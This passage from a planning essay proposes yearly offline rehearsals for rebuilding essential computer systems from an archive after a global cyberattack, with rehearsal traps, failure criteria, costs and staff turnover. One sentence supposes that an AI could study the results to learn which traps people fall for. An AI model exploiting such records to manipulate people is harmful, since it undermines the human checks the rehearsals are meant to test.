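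Recovery is often slow even after ordinary attacks. *How Long Does Ransomware Recovery Take?* (Quinn, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of organisations hit by ransomware take over six weeks to return to normal. After a worldwide attack, planners could reasonably aim to restore a few essential services within days and expect large organisations to need years.

### A yearly rebuild by people who did not make the archive

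Before NotPetya, Maersk had no plan for losing all its computers, according to Banks. The British Library now advises other institutions to practise regularly for a total outage. In Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Powell calls it "absolutely critical" to have a routine for making sure that offline backups work.

For a seed, eight people from another institution could rehearse the rebuild once a year. They would get the printed instructions, some of the test computers and one set of discs, and spend two weeks in a building with no network, phones or AI models. The archive's makers could watch but not answer questions.

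The organisers should throw dice to choose the site, the capture date and the set of discs, so that nobody can prepare a particular copy. A set used in a rehearsal should not go back into the vault, so custodians need to make spare sets at every capture. If one set in ten had a serious fault, drawing one a year would have a 65% chance of finding a faulty set within ten years. Drawing three a year would raise this to 96%, and the team would only have to read and hash the two extra sets.

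The team would set up a file and name server for one office, repeat the disconnected-build test on a few programs, and admit 1,000 invented patient records. The organisers would also set traps, such as altering one disc, putting forbidden characters in a few records, leaving a memory stick on a desk, and delivering an official-looking letter with an urgent fix. On the third day, they should send home whoever the others have relied on most. PwC found that the HSE's recovery depended heavily on a few people, whose workload probably slowed it down.

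The custodians have to decide beforehand what counts as failure. Untested recovery targets are unreliable. *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the recovery company Fenix24 found that only four of more than 800 clients came close to their targets of 24 to 48 hours. The limits below are suggestions.

| What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
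| Missing items | The team needs anything from outside, even a cable or a password |
| Hours to the first working service | More than 72 |
| Unreadable media | A needed file is unreadable on both the chosen set and a spare |
| Undocumented steps | The team cannot continue without asking the archive's makers |
| Traps | The team uses the altered disc, the memory stick or the false fix, or admits a forbidden record |
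| Stray connections | Any trusted machine touches an outside network |

A missing cable is a failure even if somebody could buy one in five minutes, because the shop might be shut after a real attack. A slow rebuild is less serious, and the team should not skip checks to meet the time limit. *Businesses are putting themselves at risk of cyberattacks* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar warning that companies endanger themselves by recovering too fast.

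After a failed rehearsal, the custodians should correct the fault and try again within three months. They need a new team, because the first one now knows the answer. The custodians should keep the detailed results on paper, since an AI could use them to learn which traps people fall for.

### Renewal, money and skills

Rehearsals will reveal gaps in old copies, and custodians should fill them without changing those copies. If the 2023 copy lacks a driver, they can put the driver on an extra disc with its own hash. The label should give the dates the driver was published and captured. Corrections to the printed instructions can go on a dated sheet next to the originals.

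At a rough guess of $500 a day per person, a rehearsal would cost $40,000 in wages. Storage, discs and replacement computers might bring the total to $100,000 a year. To cover that, an endowment that paid out 3% a year after inflation would have to be about $3.3 million. A yearly grant would be easier to get at first, but after ten years without an attack, the archive would be an obvious thing to cut. Hospitals and power companies may be more willing to keep paying if their own staff take part, because the practice would also help them recover from ransomware attacks.

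Skills disappear as people change jobs. If 15% of the archive's makers left each year, only about a fifth would remain after ten years. They may be hard to replace. The British Library's technology department was understaffed even before the attack, and the library expected trouble hiring specialists at its existing pay. Programmers who normally work with an AI model would also need practice at finding faults without one.

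With a new team of eight each year, ten rehearsals would give 80 people experience of rebuilding a working system from the archive. The organisers should choose team members from different regions and keep their addresses on paper at each site, so that custodians can find some of them without a phone.
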